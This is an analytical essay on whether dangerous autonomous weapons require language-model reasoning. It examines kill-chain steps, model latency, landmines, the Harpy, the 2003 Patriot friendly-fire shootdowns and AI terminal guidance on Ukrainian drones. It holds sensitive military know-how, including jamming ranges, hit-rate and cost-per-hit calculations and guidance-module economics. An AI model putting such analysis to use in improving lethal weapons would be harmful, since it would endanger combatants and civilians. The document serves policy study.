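# Do dangerous autonomous weapons need language-model reasoning, or are narrow perception, planning and control enough?

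## What a weapon must do to act alone, and where a language model could enter

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Fixed rules can give a weapon this ability, and so can small neural networks that recognise one type of object. A language model might also be able to do so. Language models are large neural networks, trained mainly on text and often also on images, that can follow instructions and reason across many subjects. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models.

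Lawmakers and companies need to know whether a weapon must have language-model reasoning to be dangerous, or whether it is enough that it can see, steer and fly. The answer affects whether a rule should apply to a type of model, something the weapon does, or a part inside it. If simple software is enough, limiting language models won't make the weapon less dangerous. But a rule about weapons may not cover a language model that draws up target lists in an office, if that is where the danger comes from.

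The word "AI" hides this choice. Some autonomous weapons contain no AI. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) note that some classifications of autonomous weapons include landmines, and that the UN talks on these weapons have mostly not treated AI as essential to defining them. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) sort military AI into types, from logistics software to drone swarms, and find that a criticism of one type often does not apply to another. They would like the debate to avoid the term as far as possible.

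### One strike, step by step

Military planners break an attack into a sequence called the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Roboticists divide a robot's work into perception (working out what is there), planning (deciding where to go) and control (moving the machine). *Autonomous Drone Racing* (2023), a survey of research on drones that race through gates without a pilot, applies this second division to flight. The drone has to detect the gates, calculate their positions in three dimensions, and compute an action that gets it through quickly while keeping the highly responsive aircraft under control.

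Suppose a unit launches a small armed drone to search a stretch of road for an armoured vehicle, and the drone has no radio link home. In the *find* step, the drone follows a route set by planning software, control keeps it on course, and perception software checks each camera image for anything that looks like a vehicle. The joint targeting doctrine of the US Department of Defense (2018) calls a detection at this stage an "emerging target", meaning something that merits a closer look. That closer look is the *fix* step, which also relies on perception. The doctrine calls for a positive identification, from visual recognition or other observed characteristics, along with a location precise enough for an attack and an estimate of how long the target will stay exposed. In the *track* step, perception has to match the vehicle from one image to the next while planning and control keep it in view.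 If the drone loses the vehicle behind trees, it probably has to repeat the fix step.

*Target*, where people decide whether to attack and with what, fits the roboticists' scheme badly. Under the US doctrine, they check the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement and a no-strike list, and they estimate the collateral damage. An autonomous weapon makes a much simpler check. Blanchard and Bruun describe how its software compares sensor data with target profiles programmed in advance. If the object on the road fits the profile, the drone attacks. If anyone made a legal judgement about the strike, they made it before launch.

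To *engage*, planning software computes a path to where the vehicle will be, control software flies the drone along it, and perception software corrects the aim on the way down. To *assess* the result also takes perception, but another camera has to be used if the drone destroyed itself in the strike. According to 2018 US doctrine, a single aircraft carrying both sensors and weapons might complete all six steps, with a much shorter approval process.

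A weapon can also automate only terminal guidance: a person picks out the vehicle, and software steers the last stretch of flight. Such a weapon is not autonomous by the definition above, because a person selected the target.

### Narrow software and general models

A narrow system is software built or trained for one task, such as detecting vehicles or holding a flight path. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on autonomy in weapons, gave an example in an interview with Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it, carries an image classifier trained on a very detailed set of pictures of Russian tanks. The classifier only labels each image as tank or no tank, and the munition keeps searching until it gets a tank label. The classifier would not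 recognize a white flag on the turret unless somebody had trained it to.

Language models are a kind of general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, 2025) defines as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) adds that these systems can handle many kinds of unstructured input, including text, images and audio, while a task-specific system does one defined job. This difference in breadth does not show which kind of system is more accurate at a particular task, such as spotting a tank.

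A language model on its own produces only text, which cannot directly drive a motor. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. In the usual design, as *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a vision-language model encodes the images and the instruction, and a second component, the "action expert", predicts the robot's next sequence of movements. One network then handles what a conventional robot splits among separate programs for perception, planning and control, and the operator can change the task by editing the written instruction.

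### Why the layers run at different speeds

A model with broader abilities takes longer to respond. A drone closing on a target at 20 metres a second travels 40 metres while it waits two seconds for a model's reply, compared with 0.6 metres during one 30-millisecond control cycle.

The drone can keep flying on its last instruction while it waits two seconds for a reply, so it will not necessarily miss by 40 metres. If the vehicle is parked, little will have changed when the reply arrives. But a truck doing 10 metres a second will have moved 20 metres, and the wind will have pushed the drone around. A two-second reply is therefore fast enough for high-level planning, such as deciding which road to search next, but too slow for controlling the dive or for the perception that control relies on.

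Two seconds is a realistic delay, though a fast system does far better. *vla.cpp* (2026) reports round trips of 0.11 to 3.65 seconds for one vision-language-action model driving a robot arm, depending on the computing set-up. The drone would travel between 2 and 73 metres in that time. Some of the delay comes from how these models produce output. *ActionFlow* (2025) explains that designs such as RT-2 and OpenVLA generate each piece of a movement from the pieces before it, so the delay grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. Most such models manage 3 to 10 outputs a second, according to *Threading Optimization for Vision-Language-Action Model Inference in Low-Cost Smart Agricultural Manipulation* (2026), while industrial robot controllers need 500 or more.

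The fastest models are narrowing the gap. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) reports that the model's computation took about 62 milliseconds on one robot, while reading the image out of the main camera took about 33 milliseconds. The drone would travel 1.2 metres in those 62 milliseconds.

Even a small delay can lower success when the target moves. Wen and colleagues tested simulated robot arms on objects moving at 0.1 metres a second and added a delay of 100 milliseconds, in which the object moves one centimetre. Success fell from 71.5% to 40.5% on one task and from 86.5% to 74.0% on another. They attribute the losses to the model acting on an out-of-date picture and the arm standing still while it waits. Letting the arm continue with movements the model has already predicted removes the pauses and recovers some of the lost success. A gripper needs finer aim than most weapons do, so we can infer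 little about drones from these percentages, but an out-of-date picture is a problem for anything chasing a moving target.

Speed is a reason to keep a slow language model out of a weapon's innermost control loop. But the model can still set the goal while a fast, narrow controller flies the weapon, so speed is only a weak reason to expect the weapon to have no language model at all.

### Three places where a language model can enter

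The most obvious place for a language model is inside the weapon system, meaning the munition and the equipment that directs it. Boulanin (2025), in *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems*, sees three possible gains. A model might recognize how the people and objects in a scene relate to one another, whereas today's detectors pick out separate objects. It might also turn spoken orders into a plan, and adapt to situations the designers had not foreseen.

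Sources disagree about whether the model has to be on board the weapon, though they are discussing different stages of an attack. Horowitz argues that an effective autonomous weapon generally has no data link, so a model that runs only in a distant data centre cannot power one. That argument concerns selecting and striking the target after the link has gone. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* addresses everything that leads up to that moment. It says that drones of the kind already flying in Ukraine often pair a small vision model on board with heavier computing in the cloud, and that a leading model can help such a drone to kill without being on board.

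Much of what leads up to an attack is the choice of targets, and a language model can enter there as part of a decision-support system, software that proposes targets or plans for a human to approve. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish these systems from autonomous weapons by phase. Autonomous weapons act only while a mission is being carried out, whereas decision-support systems work across several phases, including the earlier ones in which staff draw up target lists. A false identification by an autonomous weapon can kill at once, but one by a decision-support system kills only if a person acts on it. That is some protection, though less if the person has got into the habit of approving whatever appears on the screen. Speed hardly matters here, because an analyst can wait two seconds or even two minutes for the output.

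The last place a language model could enter is the weapon's development. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) considers models in two roles, as "targeters" that find and locate people, and as weapons developers that write guidance, navigation and control software. The finished software runs without the model, so someone inspecting the drone would find only narrow code.

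Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* illustrates what writing the software involves. Its task, having a drone find and follow a person through an office, has five parts: building a map from video, locating the drone on the map, navigating between rooms, detecting the person, and following them. Mapping, locating and detecting are perception, navigating is mostly planning, and following is mostly control. Known algorithms exist for every part, but the model has difficulty recognising which ones it needs, adapting them to this drone and office, and getting them to work together.

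### The substitution test

One way to see what a language model adds to a danger is a substitution test, which replaces the model with the best available alternative, whether narrow software or people. If the same harm is still possible at similar cost and scale, the danger does not depend on the language model.

The words about cost and scale matter most, because enough trained people could do nearly anything a language model does in a targeting office. If the test were only whether a task is possible without a language model, almost no task would require one. Anthropic observes that the cost of analysts' time often protects people from intelligence targeting more than secrecy does. Removing that cost would expose many more people, even though it would make no single act newly possible.

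The narrow replacement for a language model also has to exist. Horowitz's tank classifier depends on having many pictures of the right tanks. For a target with few photographs, there may be no narrow replacement available, and the language model should then be compared with a person.

If a language model picked out the armoured vehicle in the imagined strike, a classifier could probably have done it instead, and the harm would still have happened. If a language model wrote the flight software, engineers could have written it, and whether the harm would still have happened depends on how scarce and expensive those engineers are. If a language model read a whole city's messages to decide whose car the drone should look for, analysts could have done that for a few people, but it is much less clear that they could have done it for thousands.

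*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) draws a similar distinction. It treats only two classes of risk as inherent to advanced general-purpose AI and absent from narrow systems: loss of control over the AI, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Conventional autonomous weapons are in neither class. The paper uses this rule to classify legal texts and decides whole categories of risk in advance, whereas the substitution test assesses one harm at a time and can give a different result as narrow software improves or engineers get cheaper.

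### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Arguments about language models and weapons tend to slide between these:

1. Language models are necessary for an autonomous weapon to be dangerous.
2. Language models increase the danger.
3. General reasoning is necessary for lawful use of an autonomous weapon.

A single weapon that does serious harm with no language model anywhere in its making or use would disprove the claim that dangerous autonomous weapons need language models, but not the claim that language models increase the danger. Boulanin holds that generative AI, which includes language models, creates no fundamentally new risks in weapons but worsens old ones, such as unpredictable behaviour and the loss of human control. ARI, a US policy group, also plays down autonomy itself in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026). It is concerned with the spread of modern AI into many more kinds of military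 operation than older, more bounded systems reached.

People who agree that language models increase the danger can disagree about why. Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that militaries are coming to treat these models as a valid targeting tool even though they fabricate outputs. Anthropic has almost the opposite worry, that the models are good enough to do work that used to require scarce experts. Evidence that models are improving weakens Khlaaf's case and strengthens Anthropic's. Horowitz worries most about senior commanders who trust their software too much, and doubts it matters much whether that software is a language model.

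Lawful use, however, may require general reasoning. The law of war demands distinction (telling combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects), precautions in attack, and proportionality between civilian harm and military gain. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) notes that how armed forces can uphold these duties when algorithms shape targeting is unresolved. Boulanin suggests that a model with some understanding of scenes might help a weapon tell fighters from civilians and from soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, but also warns that such a model could misread a surrender. If lawful use does require general reasoning, a weapon without it may be dangerous because its software is narrow.

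A commander can do this reasoning for the weapon before launch, by sending it only where nothing except a military vehicle is likely to match its target profile. How well this works depends on how long the commander's judgement remains correct after launch. That might be the whole flight over open sea, but only a few minutes over a town.

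## Weapons that choose targets by fixed rules: mines, the Harpy and the Patriot

A commander who lays a minefield judges once who will walk there, and relies on that judgement for as long as the mines work. A typical antipersonnel mine selects its target with a trigger that responds to weight or a tug on a wire, so a child crossing a field sets it off in the same way as a soldier on patrol. The kill chain is a single event, because the footstep that reveals the target also detonates the mine.

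A mine therefore counts as an autonomous weapon. Its pressure trigger selects targets by a very crude rule, which is to attack anything heavy enough to set it off. The mine still selects in this sense, even though it cannot let one person pass and wait for another.

Mines and unexploded munitions killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, according to the yearly count by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. At least 1,955 of them died (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Mørkt år for minerydding*, 2026), and about 84% of the casualties were civilians (ABC News, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high*, 2026). The total was 10% higher than in 2024 (the mine-clearance charity MAG, *2026 Landmine Monitor out now*, 2026).

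Not all of these casualties count as evidence about autonomous weapons. An unexploded shell, for example, is a failed weapon that nobody designed to wait for a victim. In the partial breakdown by device that Landmine Monitor (2025) gives for 2024, improvised mines set off by the victim caused 2,077 casualties and factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540, together about 58% of that year's 6,279. Even a strict count therefore leaves more than 3,600 casualties in one year from weapons that used a simple trigger to select their victims. Such weapons need little technology. Armed groups have made improvised mines in recent years in Colombia, Egypt, Gaza, India, Myanmar and Yemen.

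Much of the harm comes from how long mines last. Syria recorded 1,602 casualties in 2025, a rise of more than 50%, after the Assad government fell and people began to go home. Whoever laid those mines may have meant them for a military target, but the triggers still worked after the fighting moved on. Of the 32 countries with current clearance deadlines under the Mine Ban Treaty, 26 have been clearing mines for 20 years or more.

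### The Harpy: a better rule, and a weapon that moves

The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition that attacks radars. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) dates its deployment to the late 1980s and describes it as an early autonomous weapon with simple tracking functions. The Harpy picks up radar transmissions and compares them with a stored library of signals. If it finds a match, it dives at the source. ARI lists Harpy-class munitions among systems that states have fielded for decades and that can select and engage targets under defined conditions.

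A radar signal is a far better target profile than a footstep, because air-defence radars are military equipment and a farmer does not give off a matching signal by accident. The Harpy also stays up only as long as its fuel lasts, so the judgement of the person who launched it has to remain correct for one flight, rather than for decades as with a mine.

Still, a match shows only that a certain type of radar is transmitting from a certain direction. It doesn't show who is standing next to the antenna, whether the antenna is on the roof of an apartment block, whether the crew is trying to surrender, or whether friendly troops have captured the radar. The commander has to allow for all of this before launch.

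### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, follows much more elaborate rules, and a crew supervises it. Its radar tracks objects in the sky and its computer classifies them. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on the system for more than 35 years, says it has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot will not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon.

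Hawley (2017) reports in *Patriot Wars* that an engineer at the main contractor said the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and misidentification is much more likely. Hawley's early studies found the mode's rules too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning that they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because such engagements leave too little time for a person to control each step. According to Hawley, the Army was so pleased with the results that it began to trust automatic mode more than it should have.

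On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains why. The software identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an electronic friend-or-foe query. Its criteria were very broad because they drew on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's transponder did not answer the query, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit may not have displayed. The battery had also not loaded the simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used.

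The crew saw a symbol on their screen that meant a missile was coming straight at them, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. They fired, and their missile killed the aircraft's pilot and navigator. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

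The crew launched the missile, so this was not strictly an autonomous attack. But they had little left to decide, because the system had already classified the object by fixed rules and they had almost no other information.

Eleven days later a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Accounts of this case differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then detected the aircraft and mistook it for a missile heading towards the battery. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched.

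Hawley gives a different account. After the Tornado was shot down, batteries kept their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before firing, but left the software in automatic mode. When a false missile track appeared, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference, the tactical director at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But in automatic mode a launcher at "ready" would fire by itself, and the first available one did.

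If Hawley is right, the F/A-18 is the clearer case of an autonomous weapon killing someone, because nobody had decided to shoot. Hawley wrote 14 years later but had studied the shootdowns for the Army, and offers an explanation of how this one happened. The Central Command summary did not explain how the operators mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile. In both accounts, people and software together turned a wrong classification into a launch very quickly.

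### What the inquiries concluded

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports Central Command's finding that the crew who shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense", followed their procedures and rules of engagement, and had not been negligent. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder. The RAF's board of inquiry agreed that the crew had followed their rules, but it listed eight contributory factors, including the rules of engagement and the classification criteria as well as the crew's training and the transponder fault. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

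Central Command decided against disciplinary action in the F/A-18 case. According to Hawley, an Army board had recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair because the crews in both cases had done what the Army trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the whole campaign and found that the friend-or-foe system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. It also found that the air-defence systems shared very little of what they detected, and that the Patriot's largely automatic operation, which would suit a heavy missile attack, was a poor match for this war. In 30 days the Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

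Two wrongful shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is a low rate, roughly one in 20,000. The true rate per encounter was probably lower still, since the board reckons that Patriots may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. But there were so few real missiles that two of the eleven objects the Patriots fired on, or 18%, were friendly aircraft. With 900 incoming missiles and the same two errors, the share would have been about 0.2%. The share of wrong targets could therefore change eightyfold under the same rules, because it also depends on how many missiles are incoming.

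The board also judged the missile defence a substantial success. All nine engagements succeeded or probably succeeded, and none of the Iraqi missiles caused damage or loss of life. Removing the automation would have had drawbacks too. The board instead recommended giving operators more oversight and control, and changing the software, displays and training to match.

Analysts differ on where the fault mainly lay. Hawley stresses that the Army trusted the automation naively and did not prepare its crews to supervise it. *Machine Failing* (2024), which uses the Patriot shootdowns as one of four case studies, holds that the software choices of procurement officials and contractors were central, though it does not deny that people made errors. The RAF board's finding on the criteria fits the second view rather well, because even a vigilant crew could not have narrowed a definition programmed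 in long before. A more sceptical crew might still have held fire for the few seconds that mattered.

Friendly aircraft are still at risk of being shot down. Toropin (2026) notes in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US F-15Es in March 2026. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reports the general view that a Patriot was responsible, but also cites anonymous sources who blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet. Because the Patriot's role is disputed, the incident adds little to the case against fixed rules.

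### Does predictability make simple weapons acceptable?

Simmons-Edler and colleagues want new regulation for weapons that depend on machine learning, which would exclude the Harpy. They argue that older weapons behave predictably and that earlier rules already cover them. They think modern AI brings problems that those weapons lack: people cannot easily interpret its decisions, its behaviour changes with new inputs, and its performance can degrade after deployment or in unfamiliar surroundings.

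The Tornado inquiry supports this argument. The RAF board could examine the criteria in the Patriot's computer and identify which were too broad and what they should have been based on. Investigators of a neural network's mistake would usually have no such list to read. A fixed rule also doesn't change between the test range and the battlefield, so a commander can plan around it, for instance by giving friendly aircraft a safe corridor home.

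But "predictable" can mean that we know how a weapon will respond to a given signal, or that we know whom it will hit. Mines are about as predictable as weapons can be in the first sense, yet most of their victims are civilians. The Patriot's software seems to have applied its anti-radiation criteria to the Tornado as written, but nobody had foreseen that a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder would descend on a path that met them. We can predict whom a fixed-rule weapon will kill only if we know everything that might produce a matching signal while it is active.

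Hawley's account of the F/A-18 case casts doubt on even the first kind of predictability, because a weapon can be predictable on paper and still surprise the person in charge of it. An engineer could have worked out what would happen if a launcher went to "ready" in automatic mode, but the tactical director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure.

Some of the dangers that Simmons-Edler and colleagues ascribe to modern AI are also older than they suggest. In one of their scenarios, an AI-enabled weapon selects a target because of faulty sensors, and its operator cannot override it in time. Apart from the AI, this is close to what Hawley describes at Karbala. They also list overtrust, but the general who asked for the Army's review of the shootdowns was already worried about "unwarranted trust in automation" in 2004, according to Armed Forces Journal's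 *Not by Widgets Alone*. Earlier rules, including a treaty that binds 162 countries, also cover mines, and casualties still rose in 2025.

Learned software may well be less safe than fixed rules, for the reasons they give. But a simple weapon's predictability makes it acceptable only where somebody also controls, or at least knows, what can come within its reach. That condition is easier to meet for a radar-hunting munition on a short flight than for a minefield that outlasts the war.

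Mines kill or maim thousands of people a year without a language model, which is enough to refute the claim that an autonomous weapon needs one to be dangerous. It is also doubtful that better reasoning by the people or machines on the ground would have saved the Tornado's crew. The RAF board thought the battery would have been more likely to recognise the aircraft if it had had a wider picture of the airspace. A language model in the same battery, with the radio equipment missing and the codes not loaded, would have lacked that picture too.

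### Where fixed rules run out

Fixed rules work only where a target can be recognized by a simple feature. Mines kill and injure many people because they are laid in great numbers and last a long time, but a mine works only if someone comes to it. A minefield can't pursue a convoy, and people can fence it off once they know where it is. The Harpy can fly to its target, but only if the target is transmitting. The Patriot can hit distant, fast-moving objects, but only in the air, where an object's flight path is strong evidence of what it is.

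Most of what an army wants to attack has no such signature. A parked truck transmits nothing and follows no recognizable path. A designer could loosen the rule to cover anything warm and the size of a vehicle, but then it would match ambulances as well as tanks. The two differ mainly in how they look, which is very hard to write down as a list of rules.

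## Small vision models on Ukraine's attack drones

Small neural networks that learn from labelled pictures now help steer attack drones in Ukraine. If such a network can learn how a tank differs from an ambulance, nobody has to write down the difference. Armies put these networks on board mainly because of radio jamming.

Many of these drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into the target by radio while watching video from a camera on the nose. A jammer blocks the pilot's commands by broadcasting powerful noise on the same frequencies. Kateryna Bondar describes the effect in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Russian units use large jammers to cover wide areas and protect their most valuable equipment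 with portable ones that reach 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot tends to lose control of the drone in the last few seconds, when steering matters most. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and Ukraine's own jammers often interfere with its drones. Even when the link works, it can lag by two or three seconds, which is often too slow for hitting a moving vehicle.

Terminal guidance avoids these problems by making the link unnecessary at the end of the flight. The pilot finds a target on the video feed and marks it. Software on the drone then locates the target in each new image and steers toward it. When The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, demonstrated its version to CSIS, the pilot flipped a switch, a red square appeared around a moving truck, and the onboard computer took over the flying.

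The pilot has to mark the target before the jamming starts, so the distance at which the software can recognise a target matters a great deal. Developers have extended it from 300 metres, the edge of a portable jammer's reach, to about a kilometre in combat and up to two kilometres in ideal conditions. At a kilometre, the drone is still 700 metres outside the jammer's reach. Bondar says in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* that the software flies the last 100 to 1,000 metres.

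A longer range also increases the time during which nobody may be able to stop the attack. A drone flying at 20 metres a second takes 50 seconds to cover a kilometre. If the link is lost at the start of that kilometre, the pilot can't call off the attack during those 50 seconds, even if someone walks up to the target.

### Why the models are small

Ukrainian developers mostly started from vision models that anyone can download and retrained them on footage from the war. According to Breaking Defense, they often tailored the training data to one type of drone or even one sector of the front. A high-altitude reconnaissance drone films a tank from a different angle than a low-flying attack drone, so images from one may be of little use in training a model for the other.

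Bondar says the developers first considered building one huge platform that would do everything, then slowly realised that they could train useful models on very small datasets. Such models cost less, run on cheap chips, and are quick to retrain when the enemy changes its camouflage. They may also have been more accurate. Avengers, a team that analyses drone footage for Ukraine's defence ministry, found that several small models, each for one type of footage, did much better than a single comprehensive one.

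That finding is about analyzing reconnaissance video, and CSIS gives no test scores for it. It also reflects experience up to early 2025, and general models have improved enormously since then, so it is weak evidence that a small model would still be more accurate today. Cost and weight are now better reasons to use a small model. Developers interviewed in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* point out that more computing power makes a drone heavier and drains its battery, which shortens its range and leaves less capacity for explosives and sensors. An army also has to buy the computing hardware again for every drone it crashes into a target.

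### How far to trust the hit rates

Bondar's most quoted finding is that onboard guidance raised the success rate of attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. The figures come from interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Bondar reports that several of them, from different military organisations and companies, agreed that the figures were correct.

The interviewees' agreement is some evidence, since soldiers whose lives depend on these drones have little reason to exaggerate how well they work. But some of the interviewees sell guidance modules, and people in a small industry may all be repeating a number they heard from each other. CSIS does not say how many flights the percentages are based on, and it does not compare the same crews attacking similar targets with and without guidance. If units saved the new modules for good weather and clear targets,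 those conditions would explain part of the improvement.

The starting success rate also varies with the pilot's skill. Operators told Bondar that most FPV missions succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, but that highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50%. A rise to 75% would be fivefold from 15%, but slightly less than double from 40%. The study's headline claim that strikes become "three to four times more likely to succeed" fits a starting rate of about 20%. A hit means only that the drone strikes within what operators consider a reasonable radius, so it will probably hit the tank, but perhaps not where it would do the most damage.

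A large rise in the rate is plausible, because jamming defeats a drone that needs a radio link but does little to one that no longer needs it. The exact size of the rise is much less certain.

### How many drones it takes to hit something

If each drone hits with probability *p*, independently of the others, it takes 1/*p* drones on average to get one hit. For a 90% chance of at least one hit, a unit needs *n* drones, where *n* is the smallest whole number for which 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* is at least 0.9. The table uses the midpoints of Bondar's ranges, which are 15% without guidance, 40% for skilled pilots and 75% with guidance.

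| Chance that one drone hits | Drones per hit, on average | Hits from 1,000 drones | Drones for a 90% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6.7 | 150 | 15 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 400 | 5 |
| 75% | 1.3 | 750 | 2 |

These results roughly match what Bondar heard from the front, that one or two drones now do what used to take eight or nine. If anything, the table overstates how well the unguided drones perform, because it treats their misses as independent when a single jammer can bring down a whole salvo.

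The software costs far less than it saves. At the rates above, a guidance module raises a drone's chance of hitting its target from 15% to 75%. Since that is a fivefold increase, the module lowers the cost per hit whenever it costs less than four times as much as the drone. The Fourth Law told CSIS that its module cost around $50 to $100. Even at $100, it would lower the cost per hit for any drone that costs more than $25.

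The module also lets soldiers with less training carry out attacks. Flying an FPV drone by hand takes many hours of practice, but a soldier can learn to use a guided one in half an hour to a day. An army short of good pilots can therefore launch more attacks, as well as more accurate ones.

So narrow software can multiply the harm an army does with the same stock of drones, perhaps fivefold for average crews and twofold for the best. The gain for a whole army depends on how many of its drones have the software. Breaking Defense writes of "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power" if half of Ukraine's drones had it, which is hard to reconcile with the hit rates. If half the drones hit 75% of the time and the other half 15%, the average is 45%, or three times as many hits as before. Not every hit kills someone, and the army still has to find three times as many targets.

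### Guided drones by late 2026

Ukraine bought nearly 2 million drones in 2024. Of these, 10,000, or about 0.5%, had AI guidance, though Bondar cautioned that the real number could be much higher. Bondar estimated that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have such guidance.

Later figures show how much the war depends on drones, but they don't show how many of those drones guide themselves. Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, reports that Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov puts drones' share of battlefield strikes at 95%. Dubovyk (2026), in *CIA Director*, reports CIA director John Ratcliffe's claim that Ukraine's AI-guided drones had cut the average survival time of Russian recruits on the battlefield to 20 to 30 minutes. This claim is poor evidence about the guidance software, because the software's effect seems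 hard to separate from that of the many drones that people fly by hand.

Many units instead avoid jamming by using fibre-optic drones, which trail a long cable that carries the pilot's commands and so have no radio signal to jam. These now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth (Vivdych, 2026, *20% to 70%*). Their popularity suggests that much of the benefit of terminal guidance is protection from jamming, which a cable also provides. But a fibre-optic drone still needs a pilot until impact. If software flew the drones and found the targets, one operator could attack several targets at once, a developer for the National Guard told Euromaidan Press.

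Russia has followed a similar path. It added automatic final approach to the Lancet, a widely used loitering munition, but apparently later dropped the feature, according to Breaking Defense. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, says that Russian drones are increasingly able to pursue a target after an operator selects it. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons") describes drones and missiles that lock on automatically and keep homing after losing contact with the operator. It adds that Ukrainian intelligence has reported some that search for and choose their own targets.

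Some of this technology is old. According to the same investigation, American Tomahawk cruise missiles already navigated in the 1980s by matching camera images to stored pictures of the ground. A similar ability is now cheap enough for a soldier to expend on a single truck.

### When software marks the target

Drones with terminal guidance are not autonomous weapons, because a person picks the target. In March 2025, CSIS found that people still made the engagement decisions in Ukraine's forces. But the person's part in such an attack has become very small. The tracking software needs a marked object to follow, and it works the same way whether a pilot or another program marked it.

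Removing the pilot from the decision requires one more narrow program, which has to find targets but doesn't have to understand instructions or reason about anything outside the picture. Such programs already exist. ZIR, a Ukrainian company, sells software that detects infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks, and locks on from about a kilometre away. The company says it aims to build a system that flies, finds targets and attacks them without help. The Fourth Law also plans to develop automatic targeting.

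Removing the pilot removes knowledge that isn't in the camera image. A detector can label an object "minivan", but a pilot may also know that volunteers use that road to evacuate villagers, or may notice someone waving a white sheet and hesitate. Pilots make mistakes and some commit crimes, so this protection is far from complete. But without a pilot to doubt the label, the drone strikes whatever the detector mistakes for a target.

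Detectors can miss real targets and report false ones. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could see, even though the developers had plenty of footage of Russian tanks to train on. Snow can confuse a model trained on too few images of it, and a target that occupies only a few pixels is hard to detect. After Ukraine's Spiderweb operation against Russian air bases, Russia put tyres and fresh paint on its aircraft so that they would no longer match the images stored in a drone.

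CSIS gives conflicting accounts of how well AI handles decoys. In its summary, it says AI counters decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but in its section on current problems, it says inflatable tanks and false artillery positions confuse both algorithms and operators. Both accounts could be true of different decoys. Fog, darkness and dense towns also cause problems, and mistakes in towns are the most likely to kill civilians.

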